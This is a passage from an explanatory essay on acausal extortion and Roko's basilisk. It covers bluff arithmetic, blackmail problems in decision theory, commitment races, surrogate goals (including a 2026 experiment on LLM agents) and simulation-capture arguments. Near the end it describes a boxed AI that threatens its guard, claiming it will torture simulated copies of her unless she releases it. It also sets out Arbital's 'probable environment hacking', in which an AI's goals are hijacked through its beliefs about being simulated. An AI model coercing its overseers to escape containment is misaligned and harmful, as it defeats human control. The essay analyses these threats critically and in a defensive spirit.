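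There is good reason to think an acausal threat can't work on a human, because the human has no evidence that depends on whether the threat is real. A kidnapper who is bluffing may fail to produce a photograph of the hostage, so the family has some evidence about whether the hostage exists. A person's evidence about a distant superintelligence consists of her own thoughts and other people's essays, which would be the same whether or not it meant to punish her.

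Being suspicious doesn't change this. Suppose she dismisses half of all such threats, at random. Real threats then lose as much of their force as bluffs do. A real threat is worth 9.1 to the superintelligence and a bluff is worth 10, so bluffing is still better. In general, if f is the probability that she dismisses a real threat, the condition becomes:

(d − f) × q × G > (1 − q + f × q) × c

Only the difference between d and f counts in favour of a real threat. For someone who is guessing, that difference is zero, and no value of G makes up for it.

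The calculation gives the nurse a reason to expect no punishment, but it doesn't help her recover savings she has already sent. If she would refuse in any case, q is zero, and the superintelligence loses c and gains nothing by making a real threat. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar reason for refusing to pay blackmailers.

### A dissent from 2026

In April 2026 a LessWrong user published a post arguing that the threat may work on humans after all. Readers voted it down to a score of minus eight. The user replaces Roko's benevolent AI with any superintelligence whose goal is to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, which removes the objection that a kind AI wouldn't torture people.

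The author replies to Yudkowsky that the victim only needs to model the superintelligence's reasoning about whether to punish her, not its whole mind, most of which has no bearing on that decision. A human can follow this reasoning, since humans came up with it. The author also argues that the superintelligence couldn't go through the reasoning in an isolated part of its mind and then ignore the result, because on a logical decision theory the same reasoning determines both what the human concludes and what the superintelligence does. If the superintelligence could rationally discard it, the human must have made a mistake in accepting it.

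This is a serious reply, because people do predict each other without detailed knowledge. The friends at the station clock knew nothing about each other's brains. If shared reasoning let the nurse predict a superintelligence in the same way, d might be above zero, and a large G could then be enough to make the threat work. But reasoning about the decision to punish has to include the option of bluffing. The nurse can work out that bluffing takes fewer resources than punishing if her belief would be the same either way. If a superintelligence shares that reasoning, she has predicted that it won't punish her. The opposite conclusion requires her belief to vary with what the superintelligence would really do. The author finds it plausible that the two are linked closely enough, but doesn't demonstrate it.

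The author suggests that a superintelligence could agree with itself to carry out the punishment in only a small, random share of the universes where it exists. If the share were one in a thousand, its average loss from punishing would drop from 1 to 0.001 in the calculation, and d would have to exceed only 0.00004. A punishment that rare should frighten the nurse less, unless the superintelligence made it correspondingly worse. The superintelligence would also still lose less by bluffing, if she couldn't detect the bluff.

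The author also treats the number of people disturbed by the idea as evidence that the threat works. Their fear is real and suggests that q is above zero for some people, but it has no bearing on whether they can detect a bluff. If anything, a superintelligence could exploit an easily frightened population without punishing anybody.

Many people on LessWrong dismiss the threat as a case of Pascal's mugging, a threat terrible enough to outweigh its own improbability. In the example from *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a stranger tells an AI that wants paperclips that he controls the whole universe and will remove all paperclips from it unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. A one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth is enough to make the AI comply. The dissenting author rejects the comparison because, the author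 argues, a mugger's claim is no more likely than its opposite, so the two cancel out, whereas a superintelligence might actually appear on this planet within decades and would probably prefer existing to not existing.

That difference is real, but it concerns the probability that a superintelligence will exist. The nurse needs the probability that one will exist, care about people's past predictions of it, have gained something by punishing her in particular, and find no easier way to achieve the same thing. That probability could be extremely small even if a superintelligence is nearly certain to exist. The author's conclusion also depends on the step that makes the mugging work. The author says that a person who has already thought deeply about the threat should give in even if she thinks its probability is only 0.1%, because nothing matters more to her than avoiding sufficiently painful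 torture. By that rule, she would have to obey any stranger who threatened her with something bad enough.

One commenter replied that extreme suffering must also be likely before it should outweigh everything else. The commenter thought a better way to investigate would be to write a program for an agent that reasons its way into being blackmailed, then check whether each step is rational. If every step were rational, that would be some evidence for the author's view.

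The author fairly complains that people on LessWrong agree the threat fails but disagree about why. Their disagreement weakens the conclusion less than it seems to, because a threat must meet all its conditions to work. One person can reject it because humans know too little and another because bluffing takes fewer resources than following through, and both can be right.

### Rival threateners

The example so far has only one threatener. In the discussion under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a commenter points out that it is easy to imagine many beings, each of which would punish a person for failing to pursue a different goal. Perhaps one AI punishes the nurse for not helping to build it, while a rival punishes her because she did help. Money that makes the first AI more likely to exist would also make its rival less likely to exist.

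Let a be the probability that some superintelligence will punish the nurse for refusing, and b the probability that some superintelligence will punish her for complying. If the punishment does harm H and she loses k by complying, complying lowers her expected loss only when (a − b) × H > k. When H is enormous, the result depends almost entirely on whether a is larger than b. The argument from rivals doesn't require a and b to be equal. If the nurse has no idea which is larger, the threat gives her no more reason to comply than to refuse, and she is certain to lose k by complying.

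The dissenting author thinks *a* is larger. The author argues that superintelligences that can influence people acausally should also be able to cooperate acausally, and that they would gain more by cooperating than by cancelling each other's threats. Logical decision theories exist partly to solve coordination problems, so it would be odd if the agents best at using them failed to coordinate. They might well succeed, but superintelligences with different goals have no obvious reason to want the same thing from a nurse, and they could just as easily agree to forbid threats.

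The fame of Roko's version does not give threatener and victim a natural meeting point, though a defender of the threat could argue that it does. The two friends had the station clock in common, but nothing similar connects the nurse with a future AI. Many people who read about AI know Roko's story, but its fame has very little effect on which AI eventually gets built.

The same commenter remarks that the agents most afraid of future blackmail are the blackmailers, since anyone who believes that such threats work must expect to receive them. An agent in that position would probably spend its effort placating whatever might punish it, and would have little to spare for people who died long ago. The commenter admits that this fear could also hurt the nurse, if one threatener feared that another would punish it for failing to punish her. But that outcome depends on a longer chain of guesses,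 and each added guess makes it less likely.

Another commenter describes Rolf Nelson's proposal to threaten the AI in return. Humans would commit to building thousands of AIs that would simulate the threatening one and punish it if it tortured anybody. If an inferred threat can influence a superintelligence, this one should too. The person who asked the original question objected that anyone who carried out the plan would be creating minds in order to punish them, which was the complaint against Roko's AI.

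### Acausal normalcy

The researcher Andrew Critch takes the idea about many agents further in *Acausal normalcy*. He thinks the usual stories about acausal trade, in which two civilisations simulate each other, mislead in several ways. Simulation is wasteful, because a full simulation of the other civilisation would have to contain its simulation of the first, and so on without end. Each civilisation could instead write a short proof about the other's behaviour, for example by using a result called Payor's lemma.

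Let x be the statement that both civilisations keep a certain norm, and read ☐x as "someone can prove x". Suppose the civilisations are such that they will keep the norm if they can prove that its being provable would be enough to make them keep it. Six lines then show that they do keep it:

1. x → (☐x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. ☐x → ☐(☐x → x), since a proof of x can be extended, using line 1, to a proof of what follows from x.
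3. ☐(☐x → x) → x, which is the supposition.
4. ☐x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ☐(☐x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Neither civilisation has to run a copy of the other, and the reasoning stops after six lines.

Critch also thinks that bargaining with one partner at a time is inefficient, and that a civilisation does better to find out what many others would value and produce that, so that they all reward it. Civilisations can also settle on norms and support them by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. Critch compares working out such norms to moral philosophy, and expects many of them to resemble values that humans already hold.

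Extortion would do badly in a society like this. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* had reached similar conclusions through evidential cooperation in large worlds, a theory on which agents cooperate with others who reason as they do. Under that theory, anyone who tries to exploit the arrangement drops out of the cooperating group. Critch himself emphasizes boundaries between agents. In the comments, he argues that agents need norms about boundaries before they can add up everyone's interests, because any way of adding them up already assumes where one agent ends and another begins. A superintelligence that tortured people to influence their ancestors or their earlier selves would clearly violate a boundary.

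The lemma works for any x that meets the supposition, including an agreement to exploit the weak, so the case against extortion depends on what Critch expects most civilisations to want. The dissent of April 2026 disputes those expectations. Its author fears that kind norms would protect only beings able to take part in the reasoning behind them. Humans recognise that animals suffer, yet they exclude animals from their own agreements and eat them. Superintelligences might exclude humans in a similar way. The author concedes that a superintelligence might respect weaker minds because it worries that still stronger ones could exclude it, but doubts that this worry would decide the matter.

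Critch's point about proofs also weakens one of the reassurances, because if agents can reach agreements through short arguments, a victim might not need Raemon's planet-sized brain. A frightened reader of Raemon's post said this made the idea scarier. But a proof needs premises, and the six-line proof starts from an established fact about how both civilisations respond to proofs. The nurse has no such fact about any superintelligence. If she supposes that one punishes people who refuse, and reasons correctly from there, her conclusion will be as uncertain as the supposition.

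Raemon calls the topic unsettled and thinks humans probably can't take part in acausal society yet. If they could, he says, they would be like a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not. That is less alarming than being alone with a single extortionist, but it is only an analogy, and a reader of Critch's post doubts that the norms of such a society would be in force in the years before superintelligence arrives.

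### After advanced AI exists

Most of these reasons concern what humans can't do. Wei Dai, the cryptographer who developed updateless decision theory, agreed in a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that acausal threats between AIs and humans probably don't work. But he was "pretty worried" about the time after people build advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values, because the argument from human limitations will no longer apply. He thought that fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from a superintelligence.

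The bluff calculation would come out differently if the target were an AI that managed resources on humanity's behalf and could reason about distant superintelligences well enough to detect a bluff one time in ten. With the original numbers, a real threat against it would be worth 19.2 to the threatener and a bluff only 18, so the threatener would have a reason to make a real threat. The ability that would let the AI trade with distant civilisations would also make it worth threatening. The nurse could lose something she cares about without ever having heard of Roko, if the AI gave up resources or goals that it was supposed to protect for her.

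Dai did not claim that such threats would succeed. An AI that can tell a real threat from a bluff can still refuse both. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that humans should leave acausal trades to a friendly AI, which could also remove the motive for real blackmail by counteracting its effects. That would shift the problem from the nurse to the AI's designers, who would have to decide how the AI responds to threats while philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

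## Refusing threats as a policy

A person or an AI that might face real threats needs a settled way of answering them. One option is to refuse every time and be predictable about it, since a blackmailer who expects no money has little reason to make a threat. Some blackmailers will still misjudge their victim and do the harm when she refuses. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how often that happens.

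### The arithmetic of refusing

Suppose a blackmailer finds an embarrassing letter that the nurse wrote. He would demand $100 to keep it private, and publishing it would do her $1,000 of harm. He threatens only people he predicts will pay, and he always publishes if they refuse. His predictions are right with probability a, whether the person would pay or refuse.

If the nurse's policy is to pay, he foresees this with probability a, and she loses $100. If her policy is to refuse, he threatens her only by mistake, with probability 1 − a, and she loses $1,000. Her average costs are:

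Paying: 100a

Refusing: 1,000(1 − a)

Refusing costs less when 1,000(1 − a) < 100a, which simplifies to a > 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Accuracy (a) | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $99 | $10 |
| 0.91 | $91 | $90 |
| 0.80 | $80 | $200 |
| 0.50 | $50 | $500 |

Once the nurse has received the demand, she would save $900 by paying, however accurate the blackmailer is. A policy of refusal benefits her by deterring demands, so she never sees the benefit.

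The calculation assumes a single demand, but a blackmailer who still has the letter can demand more money later. If he would demand $100 every month for a year, paying costs 1,200a, while he can publish the letter only once. Refusing is then better whenever a exceeds about 0.45.

The larger the threatened harm, the more accurate the blackmailer's predictions must be for refusal to be the better policy. For a demand D and a harm H, refusing is better when the blackmailer's accuracy a is greater than H/(H + D). If the harm were $1,000,000 and the demand still $100, refusing would be better only if the blackmailer were right more than 99.99% of the time. People can imagine a punishment of any size, so this arithmetic can't justify refusing every acausal threat. Justifying that also requires the earlier argument that a superintelligence has no reason to punish someone who can't tell a bluff from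 a real intention.

### How different reasoners respond

Soares and Fallenstein use blackmail to compare decision theories. In their Counterfactual Blackmail problem, an AI has grown rich by trading shares, and an honest researcher can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, the AI can stop it only by wiring him $100 million within 24 hours. He hates risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure the AI will pay.

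Once the virus is released, an AI that follows causal decision theory pays, because paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. The researcher releases the virus because he foresees this, and he would not have released it against an AI that refuses. The AI that follows causal decision theory would even buy a way to precommit to refusing, if it could do so before the researcher got its source code. An updateless reasoner doesn't need to precommit, because it keeps to the policy that was best before the virus appeared.

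The Retro Blackmail problem changes the timing, so that the researcher already has the AI's original source code when the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself. He has not yet decided whether to release the virus. The AI should apparently rewrite itself to refuse payment, since the researcher could predict this from the original code. But a causal reasoner regards his prediction as beyond its control, because he bases it on code he already has. If he is going to predict payment, the AI would rather remain able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might spend as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because being able to pay saves it $50 million once the virus is out.

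Choosing whole policies isn't enough to solve this problem. A causal reasoner that chooses policies will refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail, but it pays in Retro Blackmail because it still treats the researcher's prediction as independent of its choice. To refuse there, it must also assume that the researcher's model of it will match whatever it decides. Updateless decision theory combines this assumption with choosing whole policies.

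Evidential reasoners can be tricked in a different way. In the Evidential Blackmail problem, an AI believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. He then asks the AI for $100 million only if there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. His message explains this rule. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal.

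An AI with a policy of paying the researcher loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, an average of $100.2 million (0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150). An AI that refuses loses only the $150 million from a scandal, an average of $0.6 million. Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing, because paying the researcher does nothing to prevent a scandal.

The nurse's position depends on where the superintelligence is. A future superintelligence would have to predict her from traces of her life, including what she does from now on, so even a causal reasoner has a reason to leave traces of someone who doesn't give in to threats. A superintelligence in another possible world is more like the researcher with the old source code, because nothing she does now can causally affect it. In that case, her policy affects the threat only according to the logical decision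 theories.

### Commitment or rational choice

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks that refusing can be plainly irrational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a victim who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people very reliably but not perfectly, and the victim is certain that he will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz calls it "insane" not to pay. Someone who would refuse would probably not have been blackmailed, but this victim already has been and can no longer avoid it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

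He does accept that an engineer might want to build an agent that refuses, if blackmailers could recognise it and would leave it alone. On this view, supporters of functional decision theory have mistaken an account of which commitments to make for an account of rational choice. Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, makes a related point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A causal reasoner can also commit to any policy that would make an agent do better, so the success of agents that refuse doesn't show that causal decision theory is wrong.

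Defenders of refusal can reply that a commitment helps only an agent that keeps it, and that it is odd to call a plan rational and then call the agent irrational for carrying it out. They can also point to Retro Blackmail, where a causal reasoner declines the useful commitment even when it can make it. The reply is strongest for an AI whose source code a blackmailer might hold. It is weaker for the nurse, because nobody has a copy of her mind from last year that could be used to tell one resolution from another.

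The two sides give the nurse much the same advice before anyone threatens her. They disagree about what to do once a blackmailer has sent his demand. Schwarz's example is persuasive because the victim knows that his blackmailer exists, which someone who has only inferred a threat doesn't know.

Schwarz also describes a way to refuse that needs no new decision theory. If the nurse is so proud that she would rather see the letter published than submit, causal decision theory recommends refusing. A blackmailer who can recognise a proud or vengeful person has a reason to choose someone else. The drawback is that she would also refuse a blackmailer who hadn't noticed her pride.

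### Whether a person can commit

Most people can't prove that they will refuse. The nurse can announce her policy, but a blackmailer knows that she may change her mind when she sees the letter addressed to her employer. Outside help can make refusal more credible. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. If the penalty would hurt the nurse more than the letter could, the blackmailer has reason to expect her to refuse, whatever he believes about her character.

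A person who resolves to refuse threats has less need to prove her commitment to a predictor that already knows what she would do. But the predictor would also know if she would give in under pressure, and in that case declaring the policy gains her nothing.

Being unable to bind oneself also has advantages, because a person who adopts a policy after reading one essay may have misunderstood it. In *The Commitment Races Problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) recalls that soon after learning about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

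### Threateners who commit first

A threatener can make a commitment as well. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other must now swerve or crash, but if both do this, they crash. Kokotajlo worries about agents that choose purely by expected consequences, ignoring how the situation came about. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit first, often before it has thought enough to commit wisely.

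Kokotajlo uses "before" to mean the order in which agents learn about each other and make their choices, rather than clock time. An agent that learns of a commitment and then looks for its best response has moved second, even if the other agent won't exist for a century. The nurse moves second if she imagines a superintelligence's policy of punishment, treats it as fixed and asks what she should do about it. She has only imagined this commitment, whereas a driver in Chicken can see the other driver throw out the steering wheel.

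Two agents can end up in conflict even if each only means to resist bullying. Kokotajlo describes two AIs that resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different formulas for fairness. When they meet, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives a simpler case in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done.

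Updateless reasoning doesn't prevent such collisions. As DiGiovanni explains, an updateless agent ignores the other side's demand so that the demand can't weaken its position. If both agents do this, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, in which each is tempted to hold firm if it expects the other to swerve. A threatener has the same reason to ignore a target's policy of refusal as the target has to ignore the threat.

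Some people expect superintelligences to solve the problem of commitment races. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally argued that an agent could easily resist acausal influence by committing before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

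Threateners who pay no attention to incentives change the nurse's arithmetic. They might be stubborn, badly informed or committed in advance. Let s be the share of blackmailers who threaten everybody, and suppose that the rest predict with 99% accuracy. Her average costs are then:

Paying: 99 + s

Refusing: 10 + 990s

In this example, a policy of refusing leaves her better off than a policy of paying only if s, the share of blackmailers who ignore incentives, is below about 0.09, or one in eleven. This is true even though the other blackmailers are nearly perfect predictors.

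### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of refusing threats also needs a definition of a threat. "Pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" sounds like one, but a homeowner who refuses on principle will lose the house. A commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes as a test that carrying out a real threat leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it. By this test, the lender isn't making a threat, because repossession recovers its money. A blackmailer is, because publishing a compromising letter earns him nothing and could lead the police to him. Samin adds that an agent is still making a threat if, to make people give in, it changes its own preferences so that it will enjoy carrying out the harm.

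The test requires a baseline, which is an account of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a future AI will cure the nurse's illness only if she helped to build it. This is an offer compared with a world that has no such AI, but withholding the cure is a threat compared with a world in which the AI cures everyone. Another of Samin's commenters would ask whether the arrangement could have resulted from a negotiation that respected both sides. That fits many ordinary cases, but people who disagree about the baseline may also disagree about what respect requires.

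### Refusing most of the time

Samin thinks a target can do better than always refusing by giving in at random, but rarely enough that making threats isn't worthwhile. He takes the idea from Yudkowsky, who applied it to the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose a fair split is $5 each and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. The other player should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 they would have got from a fair offer, but the two still reach a deal most of the time.

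The nurse could treat the blackmailer similarly if she knew his costs. If publishing the letter would cost him $50 in legal risk and she pays with probability q, his expected profit in dollars is 100q − 50(1 − q), which is negative when q is below one third. By paying slightly less than a third of the time, she keeps the threat unprofitable and reduces her average loss to a mistaken threat from $1,000 to about $700.

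The less he loses by publishing, the less often she can safely give in. If she knows nothing about what he would gain or lose, Samin advises not giving in. She is in the same position with a distant superintelligence, because she can only invent its gains and losses.

### Surrogate goals

None of these policies helps when a threatener carries out the threat anyway. Surrogate goals are meant to make that outcome harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 post. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

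Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, explains it with two agents. Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. The plan then goes as follows:

1. Alice adopts an extra goal that is harmless to fail at. She now cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across.
2. She convinces Bob that she really has this goal.
3. Bob threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.
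4. Alice responds exactly as she would have responded to the death threat, so Bob is as likely to get his money as before.
5. If she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, the world contains one more platinum sphere and Alice is alive.

The plan does not protect Alice's money, so she would still want other defences. Its advantage over flat refusal is that it leaves Bob no worse off. Baumann warns that refusing to give in may provoke threateners into punishing people who adopt such policies, and that the threateners would aim the punishment at something the victim originally cared about.

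Each step can go wrong. Bob may not believe Alice, or may threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere. If platinum becomes scarce, making the sphere may cost him more than a murder, and he may return to the original threat. Alice also has a reason to hide or abandon her new goal, since people can use it against her. Baumann adds that if her relatives also want her alive, Bob can pressure the whole family by threatening to kill her, but only Alice by threatening to make the sphere.

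He thinks the method suits AIs better than people, who can't easily decide to care about something. The nurse, for example, can't make herself dread a platinum sphere as much as her sister's death. The closest human example he suggests is the anger many people feel when someone burns a flag or a holy book. That anger may stand in for concern about a country or a religion, though he calls the comparison debatable.

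### The 2026 experiment

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026) reports what seems to be the first experimental test of the idea. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to make language models respond to someone who threatens to burn his own money as they would to an ordinary threat.

The researchers drafted 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. A method succeeded if the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as the original model had given in to the ordinary one.

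In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made success trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers wrote instructions to correct this.

They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer both kinds of threat alike.
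- A three-step procedure used separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely. The three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is doubtful because the model refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

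Oesterheld and colleagues also looked for side effects, since a model given an aversion to burning money might waste effort preventing it when nobody has made a threat. They wrote 1,216 scenarios without threats to test for this. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by slightly more than 5 points when models reasoned in writing before answering, and by more than 10 when they didn't. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The researchers favour the three-step procedure overall.

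The experiment shows that these models, which are several generations old, could respond to two kinds of threat in almost the same way when their only options were to give in or refuse. It didn't include a threatener who could choose between the two, so it can't show that real threateners would switch to the harmless one. It also didn't test people. The three-step procedure works partly because the final prompt omits the surrogate goal and any sign that the threat was originally harmless, whereas a person who invented a surrogate goal would remember doing so.

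### A rule for one person

The nurse can still adopt a rule, without any special technology, that she won't do anything because of a threat she has only inferred, however bad the punishment. The rule leaves her free to hand her wallet to a man with a knife, pay her mortgage and take a real blackmail letter to the police. She could write the rule down with her reasons and show it to her sister.

If a real acausal threat could somehow reach a person, a policy of refusing threats would expose her to it. She would also turn down any genuine offer that looked like a threat. Both drawbacks are probably small, since she has no way to recognise a real threat or a genuine offer.

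Some failures would show up in her bank statements. She might send $20 to an AI laboratory "just in case", or find that her donations had risen since she read about Roko's argument and that she couldn't explain the increase without mentioning punishment. She could also forget what the rule was for and apply it too broadly, for example by ignoring tax demands because they were threats.

A less visible failure would be for someone who has adopted the rule to ask herself every night whether she really means it. She can be afraid and still keep the rule, provided she doesn't send the money, though she may suspect that her fear marks her as someone who would pay. A threatener who wants money gains nothing from fear that never leads to payment.

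## Resisting the argument that you are probably simulated

A rule against obeying inferred threats depends on the person following it knowing her own situation. In simulation capture, an attacker undermines that knowledge by convincing her that she is probably inside a simulation he controls, so obeying him seems sensible. The philosopher Adam Elga worked out a simple version with a human victim.

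### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the base. The duplicate is having exactly his experiences, including reading this message, and the Force will torture the duplicate if it doesn't surrender within ten minutes.

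Dr. Evil cares whether he is a duplicate, though he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. He can't tell from his memories of growing up, because the duplicate has the same memories. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and that he should surrender.

The conclusion depends on a principle that Elga calls Indifference, under which similar predicaments deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. A predicament is a complete possible world plus a particular person at a particular time in it. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same world and feel exactly alike from the inside.

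Elga argues for the principle with a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they make a duplicate of him, and both wake up feeling the same. Al has four possibilities to consider. HA means that the coin landed heads and he is Al, and HD that it landed heads and he is the duplicate. TA and TD are the same for tails. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences:

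1. HA + HD = 0.1, because waking up tells him nothing about the coin.
2. HA / (HA + TA) = 0.1, because learning that he was Al would tell him nothing about the coin either.
3. HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1.

Claims 2 and 3 together imply that TA = TD. Tails has a probability of 0.9, so TA and TD are 0.45 each. Claim 2 then implies that HA is 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore HA + TA = 0.05 + 0.45, or one half.

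Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variation in which the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes will seem to remember being Al, so those memories are no evidence about how the coin landed. Elga therefore thinks the man's credence in heads should stay at 10%.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that this treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give every slot the same definite probability. Someone with no good reason to choose any particular probability faces uncertainty. Weatherson's example is Jane, whose neighbour Mack bets on one of six horses by rolling a fair die. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses. At first she gives the die a one-in-six chance of having landed on two. Then she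 hears Mack celebrating a win, which means the die landed on two only if horse two won the race. She has no idea how likely that was, so she can no longer defend one in six.

The man who wakes up is in a similar position, because he knows that the coin landed heads only if he is Al. Weatherson would let him give a range of credences, such as 0.2 to 0.8, to being Al and the same range to being the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without claiming to know that the odds are even. It doesn't help Dr. Evil much, though. A 20% chance of torture is still a good reason to surrender, and a range that runs all the way from 0 to 1 gives him hardly any guidance.

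Weatherson also tests Indifference on Morgan, a woman who has infinitely many duplicates with the serial numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Indifference requires her to give the same credence to having each number, and that credence can only be zero. But she is certain to have one of the numbers, so standard probability theory requires her credences to add up to 1, not zero. Weatherson considers this persuasive but not conclusive evidence against Indifference.

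Other philosophers would reject Indifference because of what they count as evidence. Weatherson mentions Timothy Williamson, for whom evidence depends on knowledge. On that view, a woman who knows that she has hands has evidence that she isn't a brain in a vat, however similar their experiences are. But a brain in a vat that accepted this view would be just as confident that it wasn't one.

Elga himself is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on a race to create brains in vats. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of these brains, each in a state matching his own and each due to be tortured if it *did* surrender. After reading the Force's message, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and stand firm. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

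### Copies that may not exist

Elga's principle applies very differently to the nurse than to Dr. Evil, because he knows that his duplicate exists, while she has only read that a superintelligence might make copies of her.

The indifference principle applies only to predicaments within a single possible world. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle across different possible worlds, since everyone would then have to give even odds to being a brain in a vat. A person can reasonably give very little credence to a story that would make most of her beliefs about the world false, even if she can't disprove it. This reason no longer applies once she is confident that her world contains copies of her, because then she is only asking which of them she is.

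Suppose the nurse gives credence c to the story that a superintelligence has made N copies of her. By Elga's principle, her chance of being a copy is:

c × N / (N + 1)

If c is 0.001, her chance of being a copy is just under 0.001 whether the story involves a thousand copies or a billion. However large the storyteller makes N, her chance can't rise above c unless she treats the number of copies as a reason to believe the story, which Elga's principle doesn't require.

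### A threat from inside the box

An AI could make the same kind of threat as the Philosophy Defense Force. "The AI in a box boxes you", a February 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, describes such a threat. Suppose the nurse takes a job guarding an AI that its builders keep on a sealed computer, and she communicates with it only by text. It tells her that it is running 999 copies of her, all having this conversation, and that it will torture every copy that refuses to let it out.

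The AI has sent her a message, so no acausal reasoning is involved, and she can investigate the message like any other. She could ask how a computer that knows her only through a keyboard got the information to copy her brain, and ask the engineers whether the machine is powerful enough. The AI has no record of honesty and has an obvious motive to lie. If she is a copy, the AI is also inventing the engineers' answers, so these checks help her only if she is the original. They are still worth making, because only the original can open the box.

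She has also learned that the AI is willing to torture people to get what it wants, or to pretend that it is, and either gives her a new reason to keep it contained.

### How an AI's beliefs about its surroundings could betray it

Arbital has a second name, "probable environment hacking", for the remote root attack, in which an AI ends up serving a simulator it has only inferred. It expects the attack to succeed by default if three conditions hold:

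1. The AI reasons about what causes its sensory data, treating itself as part of the world.
2. It thinks distant superintelligences probably follow logical decision theories and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
3. Someone can redirect its goals by changing its beliefs about its surroundings.

The superintelligence would have a strong motive to run simulations, because it could gain control of everything our civilisation might ever reach just by running some. Arbital's page credits Christiano with noticing the problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion.

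Arbital cautions against any design in which a false belief alone can cause a catastrophe. It favors a check that depends on something the AI senses directly, such as a switch that its programmers can press and a distant superintelligence can't. It also suggests alarms that go off when the AI starts to imagine superintelligences imagining how to hack it.

The nurse meets the first condition, since she too wonders what causes her experiences. She is less likely to meet the second, because a superintelligence that wants a galaxy has little to gain from one nurse. She also mostly fails the third, since no single belief controls everything she wants.

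### Solomonoff induction and the malign prior

An AI might be vulnerable even if it reasoned ideally, according to an argument that Christiano made about Solomonoff induction. This is a mathematical procedure for predicting how any sequence of data will continue:

1. Write the data so far as a string of zeros and ones.
2. Find every computer program whose output begins with that string.
3. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight.
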